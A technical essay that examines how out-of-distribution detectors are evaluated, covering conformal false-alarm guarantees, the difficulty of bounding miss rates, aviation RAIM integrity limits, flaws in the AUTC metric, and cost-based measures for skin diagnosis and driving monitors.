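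*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) points out that the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, whereas a developer has only one. The true FPR for a given set follows a beta distribution. With 99 calibration inputs and a 5% limit, the true FPR has a 44% chance of being above 5% and a 10% chance of being above 7.9%. The paper proposes a stricter p-value cut-off. To be 90% confident that the true FPR is at most 5%, a developer with 99 calibration inputs should flag only p-values up to 2%. With 999 inputs, the cut-off rises to about 4%, so more calibration data lets the detector catch more OOD inputs at the same confidence level.

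Limiting the false positive rate (FPR) doesn't limit the share of flags that are false, which also depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the FPR is 5%, 83% of flags are false even if the detector catches every OOD input. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which calibrates a detector for robots this way, concludes that anything above the threshold is reliably OOD because such scores are rare among ID data. This doesn't follow if OOD inputs are even rarer.

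Someone who cares about wasted investigations can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of m inputs from lowest to highest. It finds the last place j at which the p-value is no higher than α · j/m, where α is the chosen limit, and flags every input up to that place. Flagging 100 of 10,000 inputs with a 10% limit requires the hundredth-lowest p-value to be at most 0.001, which again takes at least 999 calibration inputs. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues on space shuttle data with a 20% limit, the detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false.

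Recent work extends these guarantees to whole runs and to sets of flags. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits the chance of any false alarm during a robot's whole run at a task, which is more useful than a limit at each moment if a single alarm stops the run. The proof assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the share of flags that are false, and each outlier may come from a different, arbitrary distribution. Both guarantees cover false alarms but not misses.

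### Why misses have no matching guarantee

A detector with a 5% FPR passes 95% of ID inputs. Its FNR on future OOD inputs could be anywhere from 0%, if none of them resemble the inputs it passes, to 100%, if all of them do. ID data can't rule out either extreme.

A developer who has examples of the positive class can use the conformal calculation to limit misses instead of false alarms. Sandireddy did this with images of fire and smoke. For n such images and a miss limit α, the threshold is the kth-lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 images and a 5% limit, it is the fifth-lowest score. A new fire image that is exchangeable with the others has at most a 5% chance of scoring below it. Across two detectors, three scoring rules and three targets, the average miss rate was at or just below the target every time.

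The limit held only for the mixture of images in the dataset. At the 5% target, with the rule that scores each image by its most confident detection, the two detectors missed 8.2% and 8.6% of images that showed smoke without fire. They met the overall target because they rarely missed images showing both smoke and fire. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an early-warning system would receive more of the images it misses most often.

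This problem is harder in OOD detection, because future inputs may belong to types missing from the calibration set. A guarantee on the miss rate holds in deployment only if the OOD inputs there resemble those tested, in both kind and proportion. When misses cost more than false alarms, developers therefore know less about the costlier error.

### Sampling error and differences between types

Even for a known type of OOD input, a small test leaves the miss rate very uncertain. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 tests, this chance is 5% at p = 3.0%, so a detector that misses none of 100 OOD inputs could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence limit after n tests without a miss is 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 tests without a miss, and showing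 that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The most serious cases are often the rarest. The skin study's test set had 1,192 common cases but only 64 rare ones that could cause permanent impairment or death. Suppose a detector raised 119 false alarms on the common cases and missed 19 of the 64 serious ones. The 95% interval would run from 8.4% to 11.8% for the FPR, but from 20% to 42% for the serious-case FNR. If the detector missed none of the 64, its true miss rate could still be 4.6%.

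These intervals assume independent tests, but Sandireddy found that two of the missed fire images were near-duplicates, which add less information than two distinct images. The intervals also don't cover untested types. Suppose a detector does well on all four OOD datasets in a benchmark, and the four are a random sample of the types it will meet. It could still do badly on up to about half of those types, because a detector that does well on only 47% of types has about a 5% chance of doing well on all four datasets (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Benchmark datasets aren't a random sample, since researchers choose them partly for convenience.

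An average over types can hide large differences between them. Reehorst and Schniter compared detectors at an FPR of 5%, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The table gives the FNRs of an earlier method, SupCSI, and of their method, which combines 24 scores.

| OOD images | SupCSI | Combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet | 10.5% | 4.3% |
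| CIFAR-100 | 40.2% | 45.7% |
| Mean | 17.6% | 13.8% |

The combined method has the lower mean FNR, but SupCSI has the lower FNR in the worst case. The mean weights each dataset as a quarter of future OOD inputs. If images like those in CIFAR-100 made up more than about 55% of those inputs and the other three types shared the rest equally, SupCSI would miss fewer inputs overall.

The differences can be just as large outside image classification. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) injected nine kinds of anomaly into a simulated lunar lander controlled by a trained agent. Several detectors reliably detected disturbed observations, but delayed observations were still hard to detect. The benchmark reports results for each kind of anomaly, with false alarms separate from the ranking scores.

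A useful report would therefore give the FPR and FNR with uncertainty intervals, list the FNR and number of test inputs for each OOD type and severity class, and include both the mean and the highest of these FNRs. The highest FNR needs its own interval because it may be high only because the sample was small and unlucky.

### Separate limits in aviation

Satellite navigation has used separate limits on false alarms and misses for decades. A GPS receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites. If it has more measurements than it needs, it can check whether they agree and alert the pilot if they don't. This check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A miss is an undetected position error larger than the bound the receiver displays or uses, known in aviation as hazardously misleading information.

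The US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, lists these limits in a report on the future of such monitoring:

| Use | Misleading information | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement to other navigation | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 0.002 per hour |
| Primary means of navigation | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Guided descent to 200 feet | 10⁻⁷ per approach | 4 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |

The study assumed the limits in the last row for a planned system. From the first row to the second, the limit on false alerts becomes 200 times stricter while the limit on misleading information stays the same. A false alert presumably does more harm when the crew has no other primary means of navigation. Separate limits let regulators change one requirement without changing the other. Regulators need both limits because a monitor could otherwise reduce misses by raising alerts constantly, which would make it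 impractical or even unsafe, as *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021) points out. The two limits for primary navigation differ by a factor of 100, but this isn't a cost ratio, because the implied k depends on how many false alerts it would take to prevent one more miss.

The limit on misleading information applies to each hour of flight, not to each fault, so engineers must convert it into an FNR. Lee and Van Dyke explain the conversion in *Analysis Performed in Support of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of RTCA SC-159*. The satellites in view develop an unannounced fault about once in 10,000 hours. Dividing the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour by this fault rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour gives a maximum FNR of 0.001. If faults were ten times rarer, an FNR of 0.01 would be enough. Prevalence therefore matters here too, but it enters the calculation explicitly, as a published failure rate.

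The limits on false alerts and missed detections can't always be met together. The false-alert limit fixes the detection threshold, and the receiver then calculates the smallest position error that the monitor would catch with 99.9% probability. If that error exceeds what is safe for the current phase of flight, such as 0.3 nautical miles on some approaches, the monitor counts as unavailable. To limit how often this happens, FAA's *TSO-C129a, Airborne Supplemental Navigation Equipment Using the Global Positioning System (GPS)* requires RAIM to be available at least 95% of the time with a reference set of 21 satellites. It also requires the equipment to notify the pilot when RAIM is unavailable.

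The 0.001 limit applies to the satellite whose failure is hardest to detect. Lee and Van Dyke considered averaging over satellites instead, since nobody knows which one will fail. In their example with five satellites, the FNRs are 0.002, 0.0009, 0.0002, 0.00005 and 0.00001. The average, 0.0006, would meet the limit, but the highest, 0.002, does not. Averaging made RAIM available only slightly more often, though they had expected a large gain. Once the worst FNR exceeds 0.001, it rises quickly to values such as 0.01, and a single FNR of 0.01 keeps the average over ten or fewer satellites at 0.001 or higher.

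RAIM can limit misses even for unforeseen faults because of the geometry of positioning: a fault on one satellite that shifts the calculated position a long way also makes the measurements disagree, whatever caused it. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), a group of European and US experts working on a successor system, therefore defines the two requirements differently. It calculates the probability of a false alert assuming no fault, but takes the highest probability of misleading information over all possible fault sizes. Lee and Van Dyke rejected an alternative monitor that worked well on the fault patterns it was designed for, because it couldn't guarantee performance on others. Most OOD detectors have the same weakness, since no geometric relationship ensures that a dangerous image gets a high score.

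The aviation guarantee also has limits, because conventional RAIM assumes one faulty satellite at a time. The FAA report describes how wrong data about the Earth's orientation could shift every satellite's reported position consistently. All the measurements would then agree on a wrong position, so the monitor would not detect the error.

Blanch, Walter and Liu (2026), in *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems*, calculate that a direct test of the 10⁻⁷ limit would take more than 300 million simulated hours. The draft test needs only about 380,000 hours because it makes faults far more common than in reality and scales up the permitted failure rate to match. A receiver passes if it has no more than 45 failures. One that just meets the limit would have about 32 on average, and one with twice the permitted rate about 63, so either has about a 1% chance of being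 misjudged. The simulated faults are close to the worst possible ones. OOD researchers can also test on far more OOD inputs than a detector will meet in use, but they rarely know what the worst ones look like.

### Ranking detectors with two numbers

The main objection to keeping error rates separate is that they often don't show which detector is better. If detector A has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%, and detector B has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 5%, they can't be ranked until someone decides how serious a false alarm is relative to a miss. This is a problem for a benchmark with a leaderboard, which has to rank detectors, and for a buyer with one contract to award, who has to choose between them.

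One detector dominates another if it is at least as good on both error rates and better on one. A detector with an FPR of 4% and an FNR of 18% dominates A, and has a lower expected cost at every cost ratio and prevalence. Dominance can therefore rule out weak candidates without agreement on costs. If there are results for several OOD types, the dominant detector must be at least as good on each. In the comparison by Reehorst and Schniter, the combined method dominates a simple confidence score, which missed more images in all four datasets at the same FPR. It doesn't dominate SupCSI, because it did worse on CIFAR-100. Dominance becomes rarer as the number of types grows, and small differences may be due to chance.

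Lexicographic order compares detectors on the more important error first and uses the other only to break ties, so it always gives a ranking, except when detectors tie on both errors. If misses come first, a detector that flags everything ranks above any detector that misses an anomaly, because its FNR is zero. A more sensible version first excludes detectors whose FPR is above a limit, then ranks the rest by FNR.

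This version gives no credit for reducing the FPR below the limit. With a 10% limit, a detector with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20% ranks above one with 1% and 21%. At 1% prevalence, that order is right only if a miss costs more than 891 times as much as a false alarm. The limit also excludes a detector with an FPR of 10.1%, however few OOD inputs it misses. On a test with 1,000 ID inputs, the standard error of a 10% FPR is almost one percentage point, so chance may decide which detectors are excluded. Raising the threshold slightly usually brings a detector that is just over the limit back within it, provided that the developer can still adjust the threshold and chooses the new value on separate data.

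The remaining reply is to let users rank the detectors themselves. A hospital that knows its own prevalence and cost ratio can put published error rates into the expected-cost formula, with a separate term for each severity class, and repeat the calculation when its patients change. It can't do this with a single score such as the mean error rate, which is the same for A and B. Researchers have to publish the rates at several thresholds, since the one they chose may not suit the hospital. They also have to hold each threshold fixed across OOD datasets, since the hospital can't reset it for each kind of OOD input. The user must also have some idea of the costs and the prevalence. Without that, the user has no basis for choosing between A and B, and a combined score would only substitute somebody else's assumptions about them.

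## Benchmark experiments with areas under threshold curves

A benchmark can show both error rates without choosing a threshold by plotting each rate against the threshold. In 2023 Humblot-Renaux and colleagues built a measure on this idea, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). They designed it to penalise detectors whose ID and OOD scores lie close together, which AUROC doesn't do because it depends only on the order of the scores.

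They used nine simulated detectors to illustrate the limits of AUROC and related measures. Two invented detectors show the problem. One gives every ID input a score of 0.50 and every OOD input 0.51, while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both have an AUROC of 100%. A developer who sets the first detector's threshold at 0.52 misses every OOD input, and one who sets it at 0.49 flags every ID input. With the second detector, either threshold gives no errors.

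### Two areas and two mean scores

The measure assumes scores between 0 and 1. AUFPR is the area under the FPR when plotted against the threshold λ, and AUFNR is the area under the FNR:

AUFPR = ∫₀¹ FPR(λ) dλ

AUFNR = ∫₀¹ FNR(λ) dλ

AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR)/2.

Lower values are better. Both areas reduce to something simpler. An ID input with a score of 0.3 causes a false alarm at every threshold up to 0.3 and at none above it, so it contributes 0.3 to the area. Averaging over all ID inputs gives

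AUFPR = mean ID score.

An OOD input with a score of 0.8 is a miss at every threshold above 0.8, a stretch of length 0.2. Averaging over all OOD inputs gives

AUFNR = 1 − mean OOD score.

AUTC is therefore ½ − ½ · (mean OOD score − mean ID score). The two invented detectors have AUTCs of 49.5% and 10%. A detector that scores ID and OOD inputs alike gets 50%. A detector gets 0% only if it scores every ID input 0 and every OOD input 1.

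Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC weights the two errors equally. If one error is more serious, they advise reporting the two areas separately or weighting them by severity. With a weight w on misses, the second option is

weighted AUTC = w · AUFNR + (1 − w) · AUFPR.

### The user behind the average

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) derived this quantity in *Threshold Choice Methods*, before it had its current name, as a version of the mean absolute error that gives both classes equal weight. They remark that researchers have rediscovered the mean absolute error many times under different names. They also prove that the quantity equals the expected loss of a user who knows nothing about the costs and draws the threshold uniformly at random from the score scale. Flach and colleagues also used a random threshold in their defence of AUROC, but they set it to the score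 of a random input, so thresholds were more likely where scores were dense.

The weighted form still assumes a user who picks the threshold at random. A larger w makes each miss count for more, but it doesn't change how the threshold is chosen. A real user who cared mostly about misses would lower the threshold.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also work out what this ignorance costs. For a user who knows the costs and sets the threshold to match them, the expected loss is the Brier score. With scores between 0 and 1, this mean squared error is never larger than the mean absolute error, so the informed user never does worse on average, even if the scores are poor estimates of probability. (The bounded Brier score narrows the range of costs as well.)

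Their main example compares two models on the same data, model A with an AUROC of 0.79 and model B with 0.67. The table gives the expected loss for three ways of setting the threshold, assuming all cost proportions are equally likely.

| How the user sets the threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the point that fits the costs, reading scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
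| So that the share of inputs flagged equals the miss's share of the combined cost | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A orders the inputs better, but its score values are misleading. It is the better choice only if the user relies on the ranking rather than the values. AUTC relies on the values, and there is little reason to do so for most OOD scores.

### Re-weighting ODIN and SNGP

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues published both areas for several detectors on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Comparing two of them, ODIN and SNGP, shows how weighting affects the measure, though both methods are now old. ODIN (2017) works on the outputs of an ordinary trained classifier, while SNGP (2020) changes the network itself so that its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

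With TinyImageNet as the OOD data, ODIN has an AUFPR of 45.17% and an AUFNR of 21.97%, while SNGP has an AUFPR of 2.85% and an AUFNR of 49.98%. The weighted totals below are calculated from these four numbers and do not appear in the 2023 paper. The last two rows are for useless detectors that give every input the same score.

| Detector | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 (AUTC) | w = 0.75 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
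| ODIN | 39.4 | 33.6 | 27.8 | 24.3 |
| SNGP | 14.6 | 26.4 | 38.2 | 45.3 |
| Every input scores 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Every input scores 1 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 10 |

SNGP scores better than ODIN when AUFPR and AUFNR have equal weight. ODIN's AUFPR is 42.32 points higher than SNGP's and its AUFNR is 28.01 points lower. If w is the weight on AUFNR and 1 − w the weight on AUFPR, the two detectors tie when 42.32 · (1 − w) = 28.01 · w, or w ≈ 0.60, and ODIN scores better when w is higher.

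Like the weight in a cost curve, w has to include prevalence as well as severity. At k = 10 and 1% prevalence, w is about 0.09, and SNGP wins by roughly 7 to 43. The cost ratio alone would give w = 0.91 and select ODIN.

The bottom row shows a more basic fault in the measure. Above a weight of about 0.71, a detector that gives every input a score of 1 beats both ODIN and SNGP. But ODIN's user can also flag every input by lowering the threshold to 0, so ODIN at its best threshold is never worse than flagging everything. The detector that always outputs 1 wins only because the measure scores ODIN as if its user picked a threshold at random.

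On LSUN, the set of scene photographs, ODIN overtakes SNGP near w = 0.91. A user who weights misses more heavily than that would choose ODIN, even though it misses 11.40% of the scenes and SNGP misses 5.02% when both detectors have their thresholds set for 5% false alarms.

ODIN may still be the right choice for this user, who would probably accept more than 5% false alarms. At the lower of its two published thresholds, ODIN misses 1.9% of the scenes and flags 19.6% of ordinary images. With a weight of 0.95 on the miss rate, the weighted average of the two rates is 2.8%, against 5.0% for SNGP at its 5% setting. But SNGP's threshold can also be lowered, which could reduce its misses but not increase them. To compare the detectors, the user needs their miss rates at the same false alarm rate, above 5%, and the areas don't provide them.

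### Why the areas mislead

One problem is that the areas include thresholds nobody would use. SNGP's mean ID score on the TinyImageNet comparison is only 0.0285. At most 5% of ID images can score above 0.57, because a larger share would push the mean above 5% of 0.57, which is 0.0285. Every threshold above 0.57 therefore has an FPR of 5% or less, so a user with a 5% limit has no use for at least the top 43% of the scale. AUFNR still counts SNGP's misses there in full.

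The scale is also arbitrary. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 keeps the inputs in the same order, so squaring the threshold too leaves every decision unchanged. The two areas still change. For example, suppose a detector gives five ID inputs scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and five OOD inputs scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The table compares this invented detector with two copies, one that squares the original scores and one that takes their square roots. All figures in the table are percentages.

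| Score | AUFPR | AUFNR | Weighted, w = 0.2 | AUTC | Weighted, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.0 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 28.0 | 25.6 |
| Squared | 13.2 | 40.0 | 18.6 | 26.6 | 34.6 |
| Square root | 54.4 | 13.3 | 46.1 | 33.8 | 21.5 |

The original, squared, and square-root scores all have an AUROC of 96%. A threshold of 0.65 on the original scores catches four of the five OOD inputs with no false alarms, and so does a threshold of 0.42 on the squared scores or 0.81 on the square roots. Yet the squared scores look best when false alarms and misses have equal weight, and the square roots look best when misses have more weight. A developer could therefore improve a result on a miss-weighted leaderboard by taking square roots, without catching any more OOD inputs.

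SNGP and ODIN differ in the same direction as the squared and square-root versions. One has a small AUFPR and a large AUFNR, while the other has a much larger AUFPR and a smaller gap between the two areas. Some of the apparent trade-off between the methods may come from where each one places its scores rather than from which inputs it can tell apart.

Scores with no upper limit are even more affected, because they first have to be rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose raw scores run from 0 to 10, with a mean of 2 for ID inputs and 6 for OOD inputs. Dividing by the largest score gives an AUTC of 30%. If one extra OOD input among a thousand scores 100, it is the easiest input to detect, but dividing by the new maximum raises the AUTC to 48%, with an AUFPR of 2% and an AUFNR of about 94%.

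AUTC also fails at times to measure separation, the property it was meant to add. Compare these two invented detectors:

| Detector | ID scores | OOD scores | AUTC | Errors at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | All 0.2 | All 0.6 | 30% | None |
| Erratic | All 0 | Half 0, half 1 | 25% | Misses half of OOD inputs, no false alarms |

The erratic detector gets the better AUTC because its mean scores are further apart, although half of its OOD inputs are indistinguishable from ordinary ones. (Its best threshold here is any that doesn't flag all ID inputs.)

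Something similar happens with real scores. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested measures of a model's uncertainty on hospital records, with intensive-care patients as ID and newborns as OOD. Of the three main Bayesian measures, the one with the largest ratio of mean OOD score to mean ID score (1.705) had the lowest AUROC (0.778). In both groups, most of its scores were near zero, with a long tail of high scores. AUTC uses the difference between the means rather than their ratio, but like the ratio, it doesn't measure how much the two groups' scores overlap.

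One way to remove the arbitrary scale is to replace each score with its percentile among ID inputs. ID percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so AUFPR is 50% for every detector. The percentile of an OOD input is the share of ID inputs that score below it. Averaged over OOD inputs, this share is the AUROC, so AUFNR becomes 1 − AUROC. AUTC is then

¾ − ½ · AUROC,

which ranks detectors exactly as AUROC does. Changing w makes no difference to the ranking either, because AUFPR is the same for all of them. Everything that AUTC adds to AUROC therefore comes from the spacing of the scores.

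That spacing can matter. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) points out that a detector with an AUROC of 1.0 may have a wide or a tiny range of error-free thresholds, and that a wide range makes it easier to choose a threshold that works. The detector with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 showed why the gap is worth checking. But the gap is informative only relative to how much the scores shift between the data used to set the threshold and later data. Rescaling the scores so that 0.50 and 0.51 become 0.1 and 0.9 would enlarge those shifts too.

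*Bounded AUKS* proposes measuring the area between the cumulative distributions of ID and OOD scores over a limited range of thresholds. For scores between 0 and 1, the area over the full range equals 1 − 2 · AUTC whenever OOD scores are at least as likely as ID scores to exceed each threshold, although the paper says that no existing metric directly quantifies the separation between score distributions. Limiting the range removes thresholds that nobody would use, but the two errors are still weighted equally because the gap between the distributions at any threshold is 1 − FPR − FNR. Squaring the scores also still changes the result unless the limits change with them.

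### One threshold for every OOD dataset

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also reported error rates at fixed thresholds, and these rates are easier to use than the areas. They kept each detector's threshold the same for all OOD datasets, which shows how much its miss rate varies between them. At 5% false alarms, ODIN missed 50.92% of house numbers and 11.40% of scenes.

FPR95 makes a detector look better than it would in use because it sets a different threshold for each OOD dataset. For ODIN, catching 95% of the scenes requires an FPR between 5% and 19.6%, while catching 95% of the house numbers requires one above 19.6%. A working system needs a single threshold, chosen before anyone knows which kind of image will arrive. A threshold that catches 95% of the scenes would miss between 17.0% and 50.92% of the house numbers.

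Some later work avoids this by setting the threshold from ID data alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of detectors for graph data, sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the ID scores and reports the share of OOD inputs that score below it. It also reports average precision separately for each prevalence. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the share of OOD inputs caught at an FPR of 5%. Such a threshold stays the same across OOD datasets, so a reader can see how much a single detector's miss rate varies between them.

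The same objection applies to any other part of the detector that someone tunes to the test. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examined detectors that learn how to combine signals from examples of OOD images. These detectors are usually tested on held-out images from the same OOD dataset, which a detector can pass easily by merely learning to recognise that dataset. Tests that held out whole datasets instead showed that recognising the dataset accounted for most of the performance measured under the usual protocol.

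A detector that isn't tuned separately for each OOD dataset can still use different thresholds for different inputs. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a detector for tissue images whose known classes include healthy tissue and several familiar abnormalities. A global threshold that accepted 99% of all known-class scores worked for healthy tissue but rejected a significant fraction of the familiar abnormalities, because their scores were distributed differently. The detector therefore uses a separate threshold for each predicted class. This is compatible with the single-threshold protocol because the system has each image's predicted class but has no way to tell which OOD dataset an image came from.

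However, using a fixed threshold doesn't ensure that detector rankings hold across settings. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on seventeen ID datasets. The detectors use vision-language models, which match images to written class names without further training. With the threshold set so that 95% of ID images passed, every detector let through more than 80% of OOD images on at least one dataset. Changing only the vision-language model changed the best detector in 7 of 13 comparisons.

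De la Jara and colleagues attribute the reversals to what each score measures. MaxLogit measures how strongly an image matches its best class name, while MCM measures how much stronger that match is than the others. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, MaxLogit had an error rate of 2% and MCM 23%. MCM does better on ImageNet, because ordinary images there tend to match one of the 1,000 class names much more strongly than the rest. They recommend reporting the worst result across ID datasets and testing again whenever the ID data or the model changes.

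Miss rates also depend on whether the OOD datasets contain in-distribution images. When a detector correctly accepts such an image, the benchmark counts a miss, and choosing a different summary score does not correct this. De la Jara and colleagues confirmed a duplicate between ImageNet and Places, which researchers often use as an OOD dataset for ImageNet. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), cleaning 11 popular OOD datasets lowered the reported FPR@95 on every one, from 22.6% to 12.2% on average.

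The same benchmark shows that progress since ODIN and SNGP has been uneven. Of the 21 detectors it covers, all of which work on already trained networks, those based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes, were the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network. One large model, EVA02-L-448, had a mean FPR@95 of 21.2% on the other OOD datasets but 65.0% on the new one, where no combination of model and detector got below 64.4%.

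### What happened to AUTC

AUTC has not replaced the measures it was meant to improve on. In their 2024 survey, Lu and colleagues list AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95 as the common choices. Gutbrod and colleagues use these three and the F1 score for their 2025 medical benchmarks, combining the two versions of AUPR into a harmonic mean. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an AI system that writes research papers. A sample paper in the report even cites Humblot-Renaux and colleagues as the reference for AUROC and FPR@95.

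A welding study did engage with AUTC before choosing something else. Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, built a model that predicts weld quality from current and voltage, trained it on one type of joint and tested it on another. They note that AUTC deliberately ignores whether the model classifies ID inputs correctly. Their own score combines the model's performance on ID data with its drop on OOD data:

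score = (β · ID + ID − OOD) / (β · ID + ID),

where ID and OOD stand for the accuracy or F1 score on each kind of data. They set β to 0.5 to balance the two aims. By this score, their method reached 0.35 on the model that classified welds best, compared with 0.25 for ODIN.

The formula doesn't achieve the balance. Dividing through gives

score = 1 − OOD / [(1 + β) · ID],

so the score depends only on the ratio of the two performances. A model with an accuracy of 90% on ID data and 60% on OOD data scores 0.56, and so does one with 60% and 40%. Changing β rescales the results but can't change which model ranks first. The score also contains neither an FPR nor an FNR, so a manufacturer couldn't use it to work out how many good predictions the detector would interrupt or how many unfamiliar welds it would let through.

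## Experiments that model the consequences of each error

Even a full set of error rates doesn't measure what happens after a detector flags an input or lets it through. Some researchers have tried to measure this directly, either by giving each outcome a penalty and adding up the penalties, or by letting a simulated car, drone or robot act on the alarms and recording how it performs.

### Penalties for skin diagnoses

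Guha Roy and colleagues used penalties for their skin classifier. The two penalties described earlier, for missing a rare condition and for abstaining needlessly, belong to a matrix that also covers wrong answers on common conditions:

| | System names a condition | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Common condition | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Rare condition | 1 | 0 |

The experiment compared two ensembles, each a group of five networks that pool their scores. The baseline put all rare training conditions into a single "other" class. The new ensemble gave each condition its own class and mixed networks with different kinds of pre-training. It raised the AUROC from 76.4% to 83.0% and had a lower total penalty at every level of recall. Its total penalty was lowest at a recall of 92%, where it missed about 75 of the 937 rare cases in the test set.

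The best recall is this high partly because the classifier is often wrong on common conditions too. The new ensemble classifies 76.3% of common cases correctly, so the average penalty for answering on a common case is 0.237 points. The penalty for abstaining is 0.5, which is 0.263 more. A miss is therefore penalized about 3.8 times as heavily as an average false alarm, rather than twice as heavily.

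The mix of cases also matters. On the test set, abstaining on all 2,129 cases would lose 596 points, and answering all of them would lose about 1,220. At the original data's 20% prevalence, abstaining on everything would lose 400 points per 1,000 cases, and answering everything would lose about 390. Abstaining is much less useful on that mix, so a system's best recall there would probably be below 92%.

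### Adding severity to the matrix

The matrix penalizes all misses equally, and it also penalizes all mistakes among common conditions equally. Confusing melanoma with an ordinary mole carries a 1-point penalty, as does confusing acne with folliculitis.

The matrix could set a different penalty for misses in each of the dermatologists' three risk groups for the rare conditions. The last two columns of the table compare the flat penalty with invented penalties of 1 point for missing a low-risk case, 5 for a medium-risk case and 50 for a high-risk case.

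| Risk group | Rare cases | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, new ensemble | Share of possible miss cost, flat | Share, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 577 | 75.1% | 83.3% | 62% | 11% |
| Medium | 296 | 77.9% | 81.4% | 32% | 28% |
| High | 64 | 81.6% | 89.2% | 7% | 61% |

The new ensemble is ahead on AUROC in all three groups, so no choice of severity weights would put the baseline ahead, but the weights would change the threshold. The average penalty for a miss would be 5.6 points, about 21 times that for a false alarm. At 20% prevalence, answering everything would incur about 1,310 penalty points per 1,000 cases, and abstaining on everything would still incur 400.

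A weighted total would also depend heavily on very few patients. With only 64 high-risk cases, the AUROC of 89.2% has a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points. Guha Roy and colleagues report each group's AUROC but not its number of misses, so readers can't calculate the weighted total at 92% recall. If the ensemble missed 8% of every group, it would miss about five high-risk cases, and its misses across all groups would total about 420 points. One more high-risk miss would add 50 points.

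### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Penalties on single answers don't capture what a machine does next. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that can. A monitor, in their terms, is a detector that watches a perception model, such as one that looks for pedestrians, and triggers a safe action when it raises an alarm. They score what follows each prediction twice, once for safety and once for progress with the mission. Averaged over the test inputs, the measures are:

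- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it.
- Residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that the system would have with no monitor.

In the simplest case, an input scores 0 for safety if the model is wrong and the monitor stays silent, and 1 otherwise. It scores 0 for the mission if the model is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. The "positive" inputs are then the ones that the model gets wrong. If they make up a share e of all inputs,

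safety gain = e · recall

residual hazard = e · FNR

availability cost = (1 − e) · FPR.

If the monitor's task is instead to find OOD inputs, π replaces e. The expected cost from earlier, in units of one false alarm, is then k times the residual hazard, plus the availability cost. In this simple case, the three measures contain the same information as the error rates and the prevalence, and someone still has to supply k.

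Safety gain and availability cost can be harder to interpret than the rates at which a monitor flags wrong and right answers. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using images with altered brightness. The first monitor, which uses the classifier's own internal features, had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154. The second, which uses features from a separate network, had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304. Dividing each safety gain by the share of answers that were wrong, and each availability cost by the share that were right, gives the flagging rates. The first monitor flagged 23% of both the wrong and the right answers, so it did no better than random flagging, although its lower availability cost makes it look like the more cautious option. The second flagged 57% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones.

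### A car that stops for good

The measures are more informative when the scores come from events. Guerin and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to model a car driving down a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if a network detects a pedestrian in the camera images within a danger zone ahead. A monitor also stops the car if the image contrast gets too low or if detections are inconsistent between frames, as when an object suddenly appears in front of the car. The team ran the scenario 53 times, injecting image faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise.

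| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and stopped time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

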